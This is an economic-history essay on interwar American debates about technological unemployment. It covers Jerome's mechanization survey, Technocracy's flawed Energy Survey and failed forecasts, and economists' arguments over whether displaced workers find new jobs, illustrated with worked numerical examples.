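Harry Jerome's study grew out of concern about a labor shortage. In 1923 the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research institute, began studying immigration and the labor supply, and its staff went on to ask whether machines could do the rough work of immigrants kept out by new laws. By the end of the decade people feared a surplus of labor instead, and Jerome turned to the effects of mechanization itself. His staff had inspected plants, mostly in 1925, and collected more reports by mail. The survey covered 1,030 establishments with about 310,000 workers, including foundries, brickyards, cotton mills and road-building crews. The staff asked what labor-saving changes each establishment had made since 1920 and how many workers each change had saved.

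In all, 246 plants reported savings. The table accounts for higher output by comparing each crew with the crew the old method would have needed for the same work.

| Workers saved in the plant | Plants | Total workers saved |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 123 | 500 |
| 10–19 | 49 | 661 |
| 20–49 | 43 | 1,286 |
| 50–99 | 16 | 1,015 |
| 100 or more | 15 | 5,163 |

Half of the plants had saved fewer than ten workers each. Jerome concluded that much of the reduction in labor came from "nibbling away" at the size of crews, and that minor changes outweighed spectacular ones in at least some industries. His table supports the first claim better than the second, because the 123 plants with small savings account for only 6 percent of the workers saved, while 15 plants account for 60 percent.

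Part of this imbalance comes from how he collected the data. The 1928 mail inquiry covered only each firm's most labor-saving change, which favored large cases. But among the 177 plants in the other group, where the staff tried to record every change, seven still produced 46 percent of the savings, while changes at the typical plant were small.

Jerome left exceptional machines out of his examples because they gave an exaggerated idea of the savings. He also distrusted technical journals, which tended to report the successes of the most progressive firms. He worked out the industry-wide effect of a machine that combined two steps in cotton spinning and weaving. It saved about half the labor in those steps, and in a list like Green's it would have appeared only as a machine that let one worker do the work of two. But only 7 percent of mill workers did those steps, and about a fifth of mills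 already had the machine or could not use it. Multiplying 50 percent by 7 percent by the remaining four-fifths gives 2.8 percent of the workforce, or about 12,500 jobs.

Machines also took a long time to spread. Jerome traced the histories of 23 types over periods of 11 to 39 years.

| Stage | Usual length |
|---|---|
| Commercial trial | 3–11 years |
| Rapid increase in use | 4–11 years |
| Slower increase, under 10 percent a year | 3–6 years |
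| Decline | No fixed length |

A machine could therefore take 7 to 22 years to go from first trial to the end of rapid growth. Small plants kept old equipment even longer. The sample of 23 machines is small and probably leaves out inventions that failed in their trials. The figures describe how quickly successful machines spread and cannot be used to predict whether a new one will succeed.

### A moderate forecast

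Jerome expected mechanization to continue at a moderate pace, and thought a sudden acceleration was as unlikely as a near halt. There was plenty left to mechanize, since 44 percent of the workers in the operations his staff inspected still worked by hand. But employers had to pay for new machines, scrap old ones and find buyers for the extra output. In 1934 they had little prospect of cheap capital or fast-growing markets, and some industrial codes under the National Industrial Recovery Act already restricted new machinery.

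This forecast held up fairly well for factories. In Fabricant's series, man-hours per unit of output fell by about 40 percent between 1919 and 1929 and by about a quarter over the next ten years. *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years* (Field 2006) also found that total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to labor and capital combined) grew only half as fast during the Depression as in the 1920s. However, the forecast was not very demanding, since Jerome attached no number to "moderate" and assumed that conditions would stay much the same.

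His assumption that scarce capital would slow productivity growth was also doubtful. Fabricant found that man-hours per unit fell sharply between 1929 and 1931, even though manufacturers were investing too little to replace equipment as it wore out. Jerome had partly foreseen this, noting that firms in a depression try to get more from the machines they already have.

The pace of mechanization was a poor guide to the number of jobs. Factory employment fell by almost 40 percent between 1929 and 1932, mainly because output collapsed. By 1937 employment was slightly above its 1929 level, although each unit of output took fewer man-hours. Output had recovered, and the normal working week had shrunk from about 50 hours to 40, so factories needed more people to supply the same number of hours.

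## Technocracy's Energy Survey and its collapse, 1932 to 1933

Technocracy was a movement to have engineers, rather than businessmen and politicians, run the American economy. It became famous in late 1932 for citing ratios of men to machines like those William Green of the American Federation of Labor had read to Congress. While Green's federation asked for shorter hours and higher wages, Howard Scott, the movement's leader, concluded that machines had made the system of money, wages and prices unworkable.

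Scott had been trying to organize engineers since about 1920. In a 1921 newspaper interview, reprinted in Technocracy Inc.'s *The Words and Wisdom of Howard Scott*, he described a Technical Alliance that would survey the country's resources and plan its production. The Alliance soon faded. According to Time's *Science* column, Walter Rautenstrauch, a professor of industrial engineering at Columbia University, gave Scott a room there around 1930 and told him to put his ideas on record.

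The technocrats' project was the Energy Survey of North America. An early report in Time described two dozen unemployed architects compiling the data, for which an architects' relief committee had set aside $100,000. The technocrats planned a chart for each of 3,000 commodities, showing the country's output each year since 1830 and the energy, workers and hours that went into it. They had finished about 150. In December 1932, Time reported that charts for about 50 industries were ready for display. The technocrats spoke of 300 more that they considered too significant to reveal.

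### From energy to certificates

Scott treated human labor as a source of mechanical energy. He put a person's working power at one-tenth of a horsepower, so a turbine of 300,000 horsepower does the work of 3 million people at any moment, or of 9 million people working in three eight-hour shifts. About half a dozen people could run it. In a December 1932 article for *The Living Age*, reprinted by Technocracy Inc., Scott calculated that the country's energy use had grown about 350-fold in a century, while its population had grown tenfold. His argument had four steps:

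1. Machines driven by coal, oil and water power replace human labor, so each unit of output takes fewer man-hours.
2. Man-hours per unit fall faster than output grows, so employment shrinks even while production rises.
3. Under what Scott called the price system, people need an income in money to buy goods. Workers without jobs cannot buy what the machines make, and debts keep growing, so the system eventually collapses.
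4. Engineers should therefore run production and distribute the goods through energy certificates instead of money.

Each certificate would represent a share of the energy that the country had turned into goods and services. It would expire at the end of a production cycle, so nobody could save it, lend it or build up a debt. Scott's ally, the writer Harold Loeb, predicted that people would need to work only about four hours a day, four days a week, according to American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*. Scott was less definite. The *Living Age* article that described the certificates also stated that Technocracy "proposes no solution".

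The energy comparison in the first step does not measure lost jobs. Nobody would have hired that many people to turn a generator by hand, so the turbine did not displace 9 million workers. Jerome's constructive displacement has a similar weakness, but he at least started from the number of workers an industry had recently employed.

The survey's own steel figures, as Time printed them, contradict the second step. Steelmakers used 600 million man-hours to produce 11 million tons in 1900, and 770 million man-hours to produce 58 million tons in 1929. Labor per ton fell by about three-quarters, but total hours rose by 28 percent because output grew more than fivefold. Time also reported that a ton took 70 man-hours in 1900, although the totals it printed work out to about 55.

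Even if the first three steps were correct, the fourth would not follow. A shorter working week could spread the remaining work, and higher wages or public spending might let people buy the goods. The certificates would also have to set prices, and energy is a poor measure of scarcity. A haircut and a surgical operation both take little energy, but far fewer people can perform the operation. American Heritage objects that the certificates would have been another price system, and that there was no reason to expect engineers to use complete power less selfishly than anyone else.

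### Checking the ratios

John H. Van Deventer, editor of the trade magazine *Iron Age*, examined the survey and found many errors. According to *Denouement*, Simon Fraser University's online history of the movement, Scott had claimed that output per worker in the iron industry had risen 650-fold in fifty years, while Van Deventer put the increase at 23-fold. For flour, Scott claimed 30,000 barrels per worker per day, and Van Deventer found 500. By Van Deventer's figures, Scott had exaggerated by a factor of about 28 for iron and 60 for flour. *Denouement* gives no reference for Van Deventer's figures, but other reports from early 1933 support parts of its account.

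The flour claim goes back at least to the articles that Wayne Parrish, a journalist in the movement, wrote for the magazine *New Outlook* in November and December 1932. Hardcastle's *Technocracy* (1933), a critical article in a British socialist magazine, repeats the claim that a miller in ancient Athens made 1.5 barrels a day, while one man in a Minneapolis mill now made 30,000. That would be a 20,000-fold increase, or about 330-fold with Van Deventer's figure. The units also changed as the claim spread. Papers Past's *Machine-Ridden*, a New Zealand newspaper's summary of Parrish, gives 30,000 bushels, although a barrel of flour takes more than four bushels of wheat.

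The 650-fold claim for iron is harder to trace. Parrish wrote that one man produced 25 tons of pig iron a year a century earlier and 4,000 tons in 1932, a 160-fold increase over twice as long a period. In The Harvard Crimson's *Technocracy Scored by Mason as Nation's Newest Fad for Depression Struck Americans* (January 1933), the Harvard economist Edward Mason mentioned reports that the technocrats' figures for steel output per labor hour were 20 times too high. These reports may be a rounded version of Van Deventer's criticism, since both concern a fifty-year period and the errors are of similar size.

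Some of the other ratios were internally inconsistent. In its first report, Time repeated the technocrats' claim that a new machine made 540 light bulbs a minute and replaced 10,000 men. By December, Time was giving the speed as 442 a minute, but the number of men replaced was still 10,000. If anyone had calculated that number from the machine's speed, it should have fallen by about a fifth.

The New Zealand summary puts brick output at 400,000 a day per man. *Economic Aspects of Mechanical Progress*, a March 1933 article in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, mentions a Chicago machine that made 40,000 bricks an hour. In ten hours that machine would make 400,000, so the "per man" figure may count only its operator.

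Hardcastle thought the central flaw in the ratios was that they left out the people who built the mills and furnaces, supplied fuel and moved the goods. Temple's *Technocracy* (1944), another socialist critique, gives the example of a road-building machine that could supposedly lay eight miles a day with two workers, but also needed about 35 trucks in constant attendance and a large gang of laborers to build lanes for them.

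Other ratios compared old methods with the best equipment available, not with what most producers used. The technocrats calculated that 4,000 men with the best plows could have planted the entire 1929 wheat crop, compared with six million using the methods of 1830. The lower figure assumes that every farm had bought such plows. Jerome had found that even successful machines usually took years to spread. Hardcastle made the same point about electric power, which was still replacing older sources fifty years after electric lighting became a commercial business.

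### What the survey got right

The most accurate claim, and the least new, was that industrial employment had peaked in 1919 and then declined while production kept growing. Scott presented it to the American Statistical Association in June 1932, according to LittleSis's online database entry *Energy Survey of North America*. The peak probably came slightly earlier, during the war, but Mills's employment series confirms that factories had stopped adding jobs while output kept growing. The technocrats' own totals, which Hardcastle quotes, were also reasonable. They showed factory output rising 36 percent between 1920 and 1929 and employment falling 6 percent.

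These totals imply that output per worker rose about 45 percent in nine years, or a little over 4 percent a year. Hardcastle miscalculated the annual rate as nearly 7 percent, but even that was far below what the ratios suggested. Parrish had written that man-hours per unit were approaching zero. Hardcastle replied that nearly everyone would then be out of work, whereas the technocrats themselves put unemployment at no more than 20 percent.

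The technocrats wrongly extended the factory figures to the whole country. Their statement in Time that American employment had peaked in 1918 ignored the growth of services, trade and construction. Dominion's *Soundness Doubted* (1933) reported that Virgil Jordan, an American business economist, had used the census to make this point. Factories employed 102 of every 1,000 Americans in 1920 and 95 in 1930. Jordan calculated that this decline amounted to about 850,000 people, and that other occupations had added that many and half a million more.

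Jordan's figures are good evidence against a fall in total employment during the 1920s. But like Mitchell's estimate of absorption, they don't track individual workers, and they end in 1930, before most of the Depression's unemployment. Mason was more cautious than Jordan. He dismissed the technocrats as faddists but thought that the economy had become less flexible than in the nineteenth century and that technological unemployment was a serious question.

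### Scoring the forecasts

Scott and his followers made several predictions that can be compared with Lebergott's unemployment series. Newspapers and publishers often attributed forecasts to "the technocrats", so the table lists those forecasts separately from Scott's own.

| Date | Source | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | Scott, in Time | Each depression will be worse than the last | No later slump has matched 1933 |
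| 1932 | Technocrats, in Time | At 1929 output, half of the 12 to 14 million unemployed would still have no work | 7.7 million unemployed in 1937 |
| December 1932 | Technocrats, in the *Manchester Guardian* | About 25 million unemployed by 1934 | 11.3 million in 1934 |
| Early 1933 | A popular magazine | 30 million unemployed in 1933 | 12.8 million in 1933 |
| July 1933 | Scott, in a speech | 20 million before long, at the present trend | Never happened |

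The forecast of 30 million unemployed appeared on the cover of Graphic Arts Corporation's *The Technocrats Magazine* (1933), beside the alternative of $20,000 a year for every family. The publisher wrote those words, so it would be unfair to count them against Scott. But his own forecast of 20 million also failed. He gave the number of unemployed as 15 million at a teachers' convention in July 1933 and as over 12 million in a February 1935 radio talk, which Technocracy Inc. reprints.

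The forecast of 25 million unemployed in 1934 was higher than even the recent trend implied. Unemployment had risen by roughly 4 million a year since 1930, to about 12 million in 1932, and two more years at that rate would have brought it to 20 million. The technocrats were also extending a trend that came mostly from falling output, not from machines. When output began to recover, unemployment fell, even though the price system was still in place.

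The forecast about 1929 output was much more accurate. By 1937 factories were producing about as much as in 1929, and 7.7 million people were still unemployed, nearly two-thirds of the 1932 number. That total counts people in government relief jobs as unemployed. But factories employed slightly more people in 1937 than in 1929, so the unemployment was not the result of factories permanently cutting jobs. The labor force had grown by roughly five million, and other employers had not created enough jobs for everyone.

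Scott's supporters could fairly reply that factory employment recovered only because the working week had shrunk by a fifth. This supports the claim that rising output per man-hour reduced the need for labor, but it also shows that a shorter week could prevent job losses without energy certificates.

### The press and Columbia's withdrawal

The technocrats offered newspapers striking numbers and an explanation for the Depression when unemployment was near its worst. They also had the backing of a respected university and prominent supporters. In the summer of 1932, according to Time, the banker Frank Vanderlip and other business leaders were introducing Scott to their friends. The *New Outlook* articles followed, and other magazines soon rushed to print their own. Loeb supplied newspapers with material. *Social Changes and Implications* (1933), by the editors of the trade journal Chemical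 & Metallurgical Engineering, attributed the attention to the Depression itself, because people dissatisfied with existing institutions were readier to listen to such a movement.

*Time* reported that by January 1933 four publishing houses had published or were preparing books on technocracy, and the *Literary Digest* was advertising its coverage to sell copies. There were also a technocracy newsreel and a dance. *American Heritage* estimates that the technocracy clubs may have had as many as 250,000 members at their height in early 1933.

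Critics had very little to check. Scott boasted that just 14,000 published words had produced all this interest, and most of the charts remained private. Readers therefore had to rely heavily on his reputation as an engineer. When the business forecaster Roger Babson called Technocracy "bunk and nonsense", Rautenstrauch replied that Babson had never received an authoritative statement of its findings. He described the group as a "fact laboratory", according to Papers Past's *Technocracy*, a newspaper report from New York.

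That reputation collapsed in December 1932. The *New York Herald Tribune* investigated Scott's past, and professors at Ohio State University withdrew their names as sponsors of a lecture. Some of Scott's associates had wrongly believed he held a German doctorate. *Time* found that he had run a small paint and floor-polish business until he lost interest and let it decline. He had also worked on a wartime nitrate project at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, where government investigators later complained of "gross waste, inefficiency, and shoddy workmanship", according to *American Heritage*. These revelations removed the main reason for trusting charts that nobody outside the group could inspect, though they did not prove that any particular ratio was wrong.

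On January 13, 1933, Scott spoke to 400 bankers, industrialists and other guests at the Hotel Pierre in New York and to a national radio audience. In a confused speech, he predicted that conditions would get worse without a technocracy, and he refused to answer questions. Columbia's president, Nicholas Murray Butler, and Rautenstrauch soon dissociated the university from him. The American Engineering Council called Technocracy the "cleverest pseudo-scientific hoax yet perpetrated", and the committee that ran the survey split over whether to support Scott.

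Howard Scott founded a new organization, Technocracy Inc., in March 1933. The survey's ratios also stayed in circulation after it ended. In a later article, Hardcastle quotes a British radio talk from April 1934 in which the speaker claimed that machines had raised output per man between fifty and three thousand times in work such as milling flour and making bricks.

### Whether the fear itself cost jobs

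The economist Robert Shiller has argued that fear of machines made the Depression worse, because people who expected to lose their jobs spent less. The fear could have this effect even if it was mistaken. If ten million households each put off buying $100 worth of furniture or clothing, sales would fall by a billion dollars, and shops and factories would lay off workers whose jobs were never threatened by machines.

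Shiller (2019), in *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradation Then and Now*, sets out the general theory behind this argument, which is that stories about the economy spread from person to person like diseases and change what people buy and how they vote. A story fades when people forget it faster than they pass it on, and it may later return in a new form. Shiller supports his history of these stories with quotations from writers over several centuries and counts of how often words such as "automaton" appeared in books.

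Such evidence can show that an idea was popular, but not that anyone spent less because of it. Unemployment also makes the argument harder to prove, because it probably influenced both fear and spending. A worker in 1932 who had seen half the factory laid off had good reason to save money, even if they had never heard of Technocracy.

The timing makes it doubtful that fear of machines had a large effect on the Depression. The phrase "technological unemployment" spread in 1928, but unemployment fell the following year. Technocracy became a craze only after about 12 million people had lost their jobs, so it cannot have caused most of the slump. Fear of machines might still have deepened the Depression in its worst winter or made households slower to resume spending.

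A better test would compare retail sales in towns where newspapers covered Technocracy heavily with sales in towns where they ignored it. The towns would need similar incomes and recent layoffs, since an editor whose readers were losing their jobs would probably print more about machines.

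## The economists' dispute over whether displaced workers must find new work

Howard Scott believed that no economy based on prices and wages could re-employ the people whom machines displaced. Most economists in 1930 believed that such an economy eventually had to. Their reasoning relied on *compensation*, the processes, such as lower prices, higher incomes and new industries, by which technical change may create work to replace the work it removes. The economist Paul Douglas published a well-known American version in 1930 and developed it the next year with Aaron Director in a book, *The Problem of Unemployment*. The argument has five steps:

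1. A machine lowers the cost of making a product.
2. The maker cuts the price, which leaves buyers with money to spare, or keeps the price and earns a larger profit.
3. The buyers or the owners spend this extra money, on the same product or on something else.
4. The firms that receive the money hire more workers.
5. The displaced workers can take these jobs, or jobs that other people leave to take them.

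Douglas and Director accepted that this took time. Competition might be slow to lower prices, buyers to change their spending, and workers to change industries. According to a 1942 article by Hans Neisser, they called the resulting unemployment temporary. *The 'Technology' Trap* (2014), a post on the blog EconoSpeak, reprints Neisser's article at length. Neisser traced Douglas and Director's argument to the British economist John Ramsay McCulloch, who in 1825 had applied Say's law to the job market. Say's law holds that producing goods also creates the income to buy them, so an economy cannot produce too much of everything at once.

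One statement in *Unemployment in the United States* described a spiral in which a firm's sales pay for wages and materials, and the people who receive that money spend it on other goods. It also said that depressions interrupt this flow and that economists could not explain why with any certainty.

### A machine that halves the labor in a hat

Suppose 1,000 workers, each earning $1,000 a year, make 100,000 hats a year that sell for $10 each, and wages are the only cost. A new machine that costs almost nothing then halves the labor needed for each hat, and competition lowers the price to $5. The effect on hat workers depends on how many more hats people buy.

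| Buyers' response | Hats sold at $5 | Hat workers | Spending on hats | Spending on other goods | Jobs in other industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 120,000 | 600 | $600,000 | +$400,000 | +400 |
| Exactly enough | 200,000 | 1,000 | $1,000,000 | no change | no change |
| Strong | 300,000 | 1,500 | $1,500,000 | −$500,000 | −500 |

When demand is weak, 400 hat workers lose their jobs, but buyers spend $400,000 less on hats, which can pay for 400 jobs in other industries at $1,000 each. When demand is strong, the hat industry grows by drawing money and workers from other industries. Total employment stays the same in each case.

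The number of jobs also stays the same if the hat makers refuse to cut their price. They sell the same 100,000 hats with 500 workers and make a profit of $500,000, which supports 500 jobs wherever the owners spend it. Douglas thought the buyers' response determined where people worked but not how many jobs there were.

The total never changes because the example assumes that people spend the same amount overall and that every $1,000 of spending supports one job. Douglas's critics questioned both assumptions.

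### Spending, prices and wages

The American economist Alvin Hansen called it a fallacy to claim that labor-saving machines release purchasing power. In *Institutional Frictions and Technological Unemployment*, Hansen (1931) then asked under what circumstances the economy would reabsorb displaced workers, and considered the effects of prices, credit, interest rates and wages.

The hat example shows why the claim is doubtful. When demand is weak, hat buyers pay $400,000 less, but the 400 dismissed workers also lose $400,000 in wages. If the workers cut their spending as soon as they lose their jobs, other businesses gain $400,000 in sales from hat buyers and lose the same amount from the workers, so they have no reason to hire. Compensation is more likely if the dismissed workers keep spending for a while, as most of those Lubin studied did by using their savings, or if banks lend other businesses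 the money to expand before their sales rise.

Hansen also examined firms with enough market power to keep prices up after their costs fell, a case he compared with rigid wages. High prices don't eliminate jobs if the owners spend or invest their larger profits. Jobs are lost if the owners leave the money idle, or if they would invest it only in a growing market and high prices keep the market small.

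Sumner Slichter thought wages were the main obstacle to displaced workers finding new jobs. In 1929 he argued that price movements, such as wages rising relative to the cost of machines, were the underlying cause of displacement. Katselidis and colleagues show that by 1932 he blamed labor-saving inventions instead, and treated slow-moving prices as the reason displaced workers stayed unemployed. He described wages as "slow to rise and as slow to fall". If prices drop by 10 percent while a worker still earns $20 a week, those wages buy 11 percent more. But the employer must pay the same wages while selling at lower prices, which gives managers another reason to economize on labor.

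Slichter also criticized the fifth step, because technical change alters the kinds of workers employers want. A town may lose 400 jobs for hat makers and gain 400 for electricians, but none of the hat makers may be able to do the new work. Douglas could reply that people eventually retrain and that young people choose other trades. The disagreement was mostly about how long this takes, and Lubin's survey had already shown that the wait was often longer than three months.

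Some critics of Say's law agreed with Douglas that a permanent shortage of jobs was impossible. A March 1933 article in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine described people who accepted this because human wants had no limit, but who still considered the short-run effects serious enough to justify alarm.

### How many jobs a dollar supports

Neisser, a German-born economist who had emigrated to the United States, thought the fourth step could fail even if people spent every dollar they saved. Bakvis (1973), in *"Permanent" Technological Unemployment Reconsidered*, sets out two conditions that Neisser thought Douglas's argument needed. Other industries must be able to produce more without raising their prices, since otherwise some of the extra money will go to higher prices instead of more output. They must also employ as many people per dollar of sales as the industry that bought the machine.

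For example, suppose other industries need $2,000 of spending to support one job, because more of the money goes to the owners of land and equipment. The $400,000 that buyers save on hats then supports only 200 jobs, and total employment falls from 1,000 to 800. But if demand for hats is strong, the other industries lose $500,000 in sales and 250 jobs while the hat industry gains 500, so employment rises to 1,250. Neisser's objection therefore shows that Douglas had no grounds for assuming the gains and losses would cancel out, but it doesn't show that machines reduce employment.

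Neisser thought it was easy to dismiss the common reply that displaced workers could build the new machines. If building and maintaining a hat-making machine took as much labor as it saved, hats would cost as much as before and nobody would buy the machine. Machine building can still employ many people during an investment boom, when firms install several years' worth of equipment at once.

### Ricardo and Lederer on capital

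David Ricardo had raised a more basic difficulty in 1821. He had thought machinery benefited everyone, but in a new chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy* he wrote that replacing labor with machines was "often very injurious" to workers. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) explains that Ricardo thought of wages as coming from a fund of capital, so money an employer spent on a machine was no longer available to pay workers.

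A farmer might set aside £10,000 worth of food each year to support his workers. If he has half of them spend a year building a machine instead of growing food, the next year he has the machine but only £5,000 worth of food, so he can support half as many people. He may still make as much profit as before, even though the farm's total output falls. Ricardo considered this a fairly special case. He expected higher productivity to lead to more saving and, in the long run, to more demand for labor.

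Evidence from Ricardo's time supports part of his concern. Mokyr and colleagues conclude that machines did not cause mass unemployment during the Industrial Revolution, although factories quickly wiped out handloom weaving and frame knitting after 1815. Benjamin Schneider found that the new spinning machines directly created far fewer factory jobs than they eliminated in hand-spinning, according to Past & Present's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*. Nobody surveyed the labor force at the time, so historians cannot count how many of the women who had spun by hand stayed unemployed.

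Emil Lederer, a German economist and socialist, revived the argument about capital in a 1931 book, *Technical Progress and Unemployment*. He argued that machines that only cut costs caused lasting mass unemployment, while inventions that create new demand, such as railroads, and products that replace older ones, such as cars, did not. Allgoewer (2003), in *Emil Lederer*, describes his model of an economy in which one industry modernizes and the others keep their old methods. The modernizing industry first dismisses some of its workers, which Lederer called primary unemployment. Its higher profits then attract capital from the other industries, which shrink and dismiss workers too. He called this secondary unemployment.

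Suppose old workshops need $2,000 of equipment per worker and modern factories need $10,000. If investors let $1 million of workshop equipment wear out and put the money into factories instead, only 100 factory jobs replace 500 workshop jobs, leaving 400 people out of work who may never have seen the new machines.

Lederer thought bank credit could hide this process for years. Firms borrow to install machines, and the boom gives jobs to the people the machines displaced. When banks reach the limit of their reserves or firms start repaying their loans, investment falls and the earlier displacement becomes visible. The slump then seems to be the only cause of the unemployment, as Clague also noticed.

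In 1931 Lederer concluded that limiting technical change was a matter of survival for European nations. He left Germany for New York when the Nazis came to power. In the longer edition that the International Labour Office published in 1938, he kept the main argument but dropped this language and left readers to draw their own conclusions.

### Kaldor's reply

Nicholas Kaldor, then a young economist in London, attacked Lederer's first edition in a 1932 review essay, "A Case Against Technical Progress?" According to Allgoewer, Kaldor argued that Lederer treated an unusual kind of technical change as typical and was too pessimistic about the economy's ability to return to full employment. Kaldor based his reply on equilibrium theory, which compares an economy before a change with the same economy after wages, prices and investment have adjusted.

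Kaldor defended the claim that employers would eventually hire the displaced workers, but he accepted that some could stay unemployed if a machine made labor less valuable to employers and wages did not fall. According to Katselidis and colleagues, he agreed with Slichter and the British economist John Hicks that wages were the main obstacle to full employment. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had argued in 1901 that an invention could either raise or lower the value of an extra worker's output, and therefore wages. If an invention lowered that value, full employment might require a pay cut, at least until new investment raised wages again.

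The following example shows where Kaldor and Lederer disagreed. After a machine arrives, employers want only 900 of a town's 1,000 workers at the old wage of $20 a week.

| | Wage stays at $20 | Wage falls to $18, employers hire more | Wage falls to $18, employers do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| People employed | 900 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Total weekly wages | $18,000 | $18,000 | $16,200 |

Kaldor expected something like the middle column, where lower pay makes it worthwhile to employ everyone. Lederer expected the last column, because a factory built for 900 workers cannot easily use 1,000. Only new equipment could be designed for cheaper labor, and until it was installed, workers would have less to spend.

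Lederer also doubted that workers could prevent mechanization by accepting less pay in advance, citing figures on light bulbs, tires and the US Postal Service. If a machine does a job for a quarter of the old cost, workers would have to take a 75 percent pay cut just to match it.

Kaldor's criticism of Lederer's choice of inventions was reasonable. Mokyr and colleagues found that nineteenth-century economists had also largely overlooked new products, which created industries that nobody had predicted. But Lederer had deliberately excluded them, so the criticism limits the scope of his theory without refuting it.

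Kaldor's method also left out how long the adjustment would take. Bakvis makes this objection to a later version of the same theory by the American economist Herbert Simon. In one of Simon's examples, a new technique eventually multiplies real wages by 7.2 but needs twelve times as much capital per worker. Even if the capital stock grew by 5 percent a year and the number of workers never changed, accumulating that much capital would take about 51 years. Simon's conclusion about wages could therefore be correct without helping someone who lost a job at the start.

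### Neisser's race

By 1942 Neisser had to answer two established arguments besides Douglas's. Ricardo's successors held that employers would normally rebuild the fund for wages, while economists such as Kaldor held that full employment would return once wages and equipment had adjusted. Neisser thought Kaldor's side had the stronger case because it claimed less, but he thought neither side could rule out lasting unemployment.

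He believed that employment at any given time depended mainly on the equipment in place and the number of workers it needed. Like Karl Marx, he described a race between displacement and the accumulation of new capital:

jobs created each year = new investment ÷ equipment needed per worker

If a country invests $100 million a year and each job needs $2,000 of equipment, investment creates 50,000 jobs a year. Technical progress may raise profits and increase investment to $120 million, but if it also raises the equipment needed per job to $3,000, investment creates only 40,000. If machines displace 45,000 people a year, 50,000 new jobs are enough to absorb them all and employ 5,000 newcomers. With only 40,000 new jobs, unemployment grows by 5,000 people each year.

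Marx expected machines to displace workers faster than investment created new jobs, mainly because of what he knew of the 1820s and 1830s. Neisser thought that nobody could predict from theory alone which would happen faster, because the same invention can both speed up investment and make each job more expensive to equip.

### Keynes's two forecasts

John Maynard Keynes described the economy-wide technological unemployment of the time as a "temporary phase of maladjustment" in his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", which he first gave as lectures in 1928. He thought people were finding ways to save labor faster than they found new uses for it. Mokyr and colleagues quote him as saying that the world was suffering from "the growing-pains of over-rapid changes". He set no date for the end of this phase, so later employment figures can't show precisely whether he was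 right.

His other claim is much easier to test. Keynes predicted that by 2030 living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher than in 1930, and that people would need to work only about fifteen hours a week to share out the remaining work. The income forecast was good, since income per person in both the United States and Britain is already more than four times its 1930 level.

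Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week by 2030 has almost certainly failed. American employees in private industry work about 34 hours a week on average, so their hours would have to fall by more than half in a little over three years. The forecast was less strange at the time than it seems now. The American factory week shrank by nearly 3 percent a year during the 1930s, and reaching fifteen hours by 2030 required a decline of only about 1.2 percent a year. But the decline stopped, and factory workers still average about 40 hours.

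Keynes had expected people to take much of their higher income as free time once they had met their basic needs. They mostly bought more goods and services instead. People now study longer and spend more years in retirement, so work takes up a smaller part of life than the weekly figure suggests, but Keynes's forecast was about the working week. His mistake is some evidence for Douglas, whose argument relied on people finding new things to buy.

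### From machines to total spending

A year after the essay, Keynes was less confident that the slump would pass quickly. In *Unemployment as a World Problem* (1931), he called it the modern world's greatest catastrophe with almost entirely economic causes, and thought it might last much longer than people expected. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), he argued that an economy could settle into high unemployment because aggregate demand, total spending on goods and services, was too low.

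This undermined the third step of Douglas's argument. In the hat example, suppose that buyers save $400,000 and put $100,000 of it aside each year, and that no business borrows the money to invest. Shops sell $100,000 less than Douglas expected, and the people who would have earned that money spend less too. If people cut their spending by 80 cents for every dollar of income they lose, the losses are $100,000 + $80,000 + $64,000 and so on. They add up to $500,000, or 500 jobs at $1,000 per job.

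The same shortfall would follow if people became more cautious for reasons unrelated to hats, so economists could now explain unemployment without technology. Governments could also try to reduce it without slowing down machines, by spending more or making borrowing cheaper. Neisser was interested in unemployment that these measures could end only temporarily. If a country has 1,000 workers and equipment for 900, extra spending may raise prices before it creates the missing 100 jobs. But it may also encourage firms to buy more equipment, so it is hard in practice to separate unemployment caused by too little spending from unemployment caused by too little equipment.

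By 1939 Hansen had changed his mind. He worried that population growth and new markets could no longer give businesses enough reasons to invest, and Bakvis quotes his conclusion that full employment would require faster technical progress than in the past. On this view, the machines that displaced workers could also prompt investment that would employ them.

*The 'Technology' Trap* also quotes the historian Gregory Woirol, who found that by the later 1940s economists agreed that nothing in the economy guaranteed displaced workers new jobs. They had nevertheless stopped worrying, because the Second World War had brought full employment and they expected governments to keep spending high enough. In 1966 a US national commission on automation reduced the problem to a simple rule:

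output growth needed = labor force growth + growth in output per worker

If the labor force grows by 1.5 percent a year and output per worker by 2.5 percent, output must grow by 4 percent to keep unemployment steady. Bakvis objected that output per worker usually grows faster when output does. If the effort to reach 4 percent raises growth in output per worker to 3 percent, output must grow by 4.5 percent. Governments would then have to aim for faster growth, but this alone does not mean they would fail.

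### When unemployment could last

According to economic theory, economy-wide unemployment can last under several conditions, and an investigator would have to use measurements to determine whether each one holds.

| Condition | Who emphasized it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending stays too low | Keynes | How much people save and firms invest |
| Firms keep prices high and their owners do not spend the gains | Hansen | Prices, costs and the use of profits |
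| Wages stay too high for employers to hire everyone | Slichter, Kaldor | How many more people firms hire at lower pay |
| Investment does not provide enough equipment | Ricardo, Lederer, Neisser | Investment and the cost of equipping each job |
| Output grows too slowly and working hours do not fall | Corey | Output, output per man-hour and hours |

The last condition comes from Corey, who in *The Economics of Technology* blamed permanent unemployment on how society organized production and working time, not on technology itself. But a shorter week reduces workers' income unless their hourly pay rises.

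Unemployment can also last without growing from year to year. *Unemployment and the Direction of Technical Change* (2024) models an economy in which labor-saving inventions raise unemployment, which lowers wages and encourages firms to develop technologies that use more labor. Unemployment settles at a steady level, and long-run growth looks the same as in the standard theory, so an economist could not tell from growth statistics alone which theory was correct.

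Douglas's conclusion follows if each step of his argument holds, and Lederer's follows if capital and wages behave as he assumed. Neither economist could show from theory how strongly buyers respond to a price cut or how many workers a given investment employs. These quantities also vary between industries and over time, so a study of hat making would not settle the question for steel.

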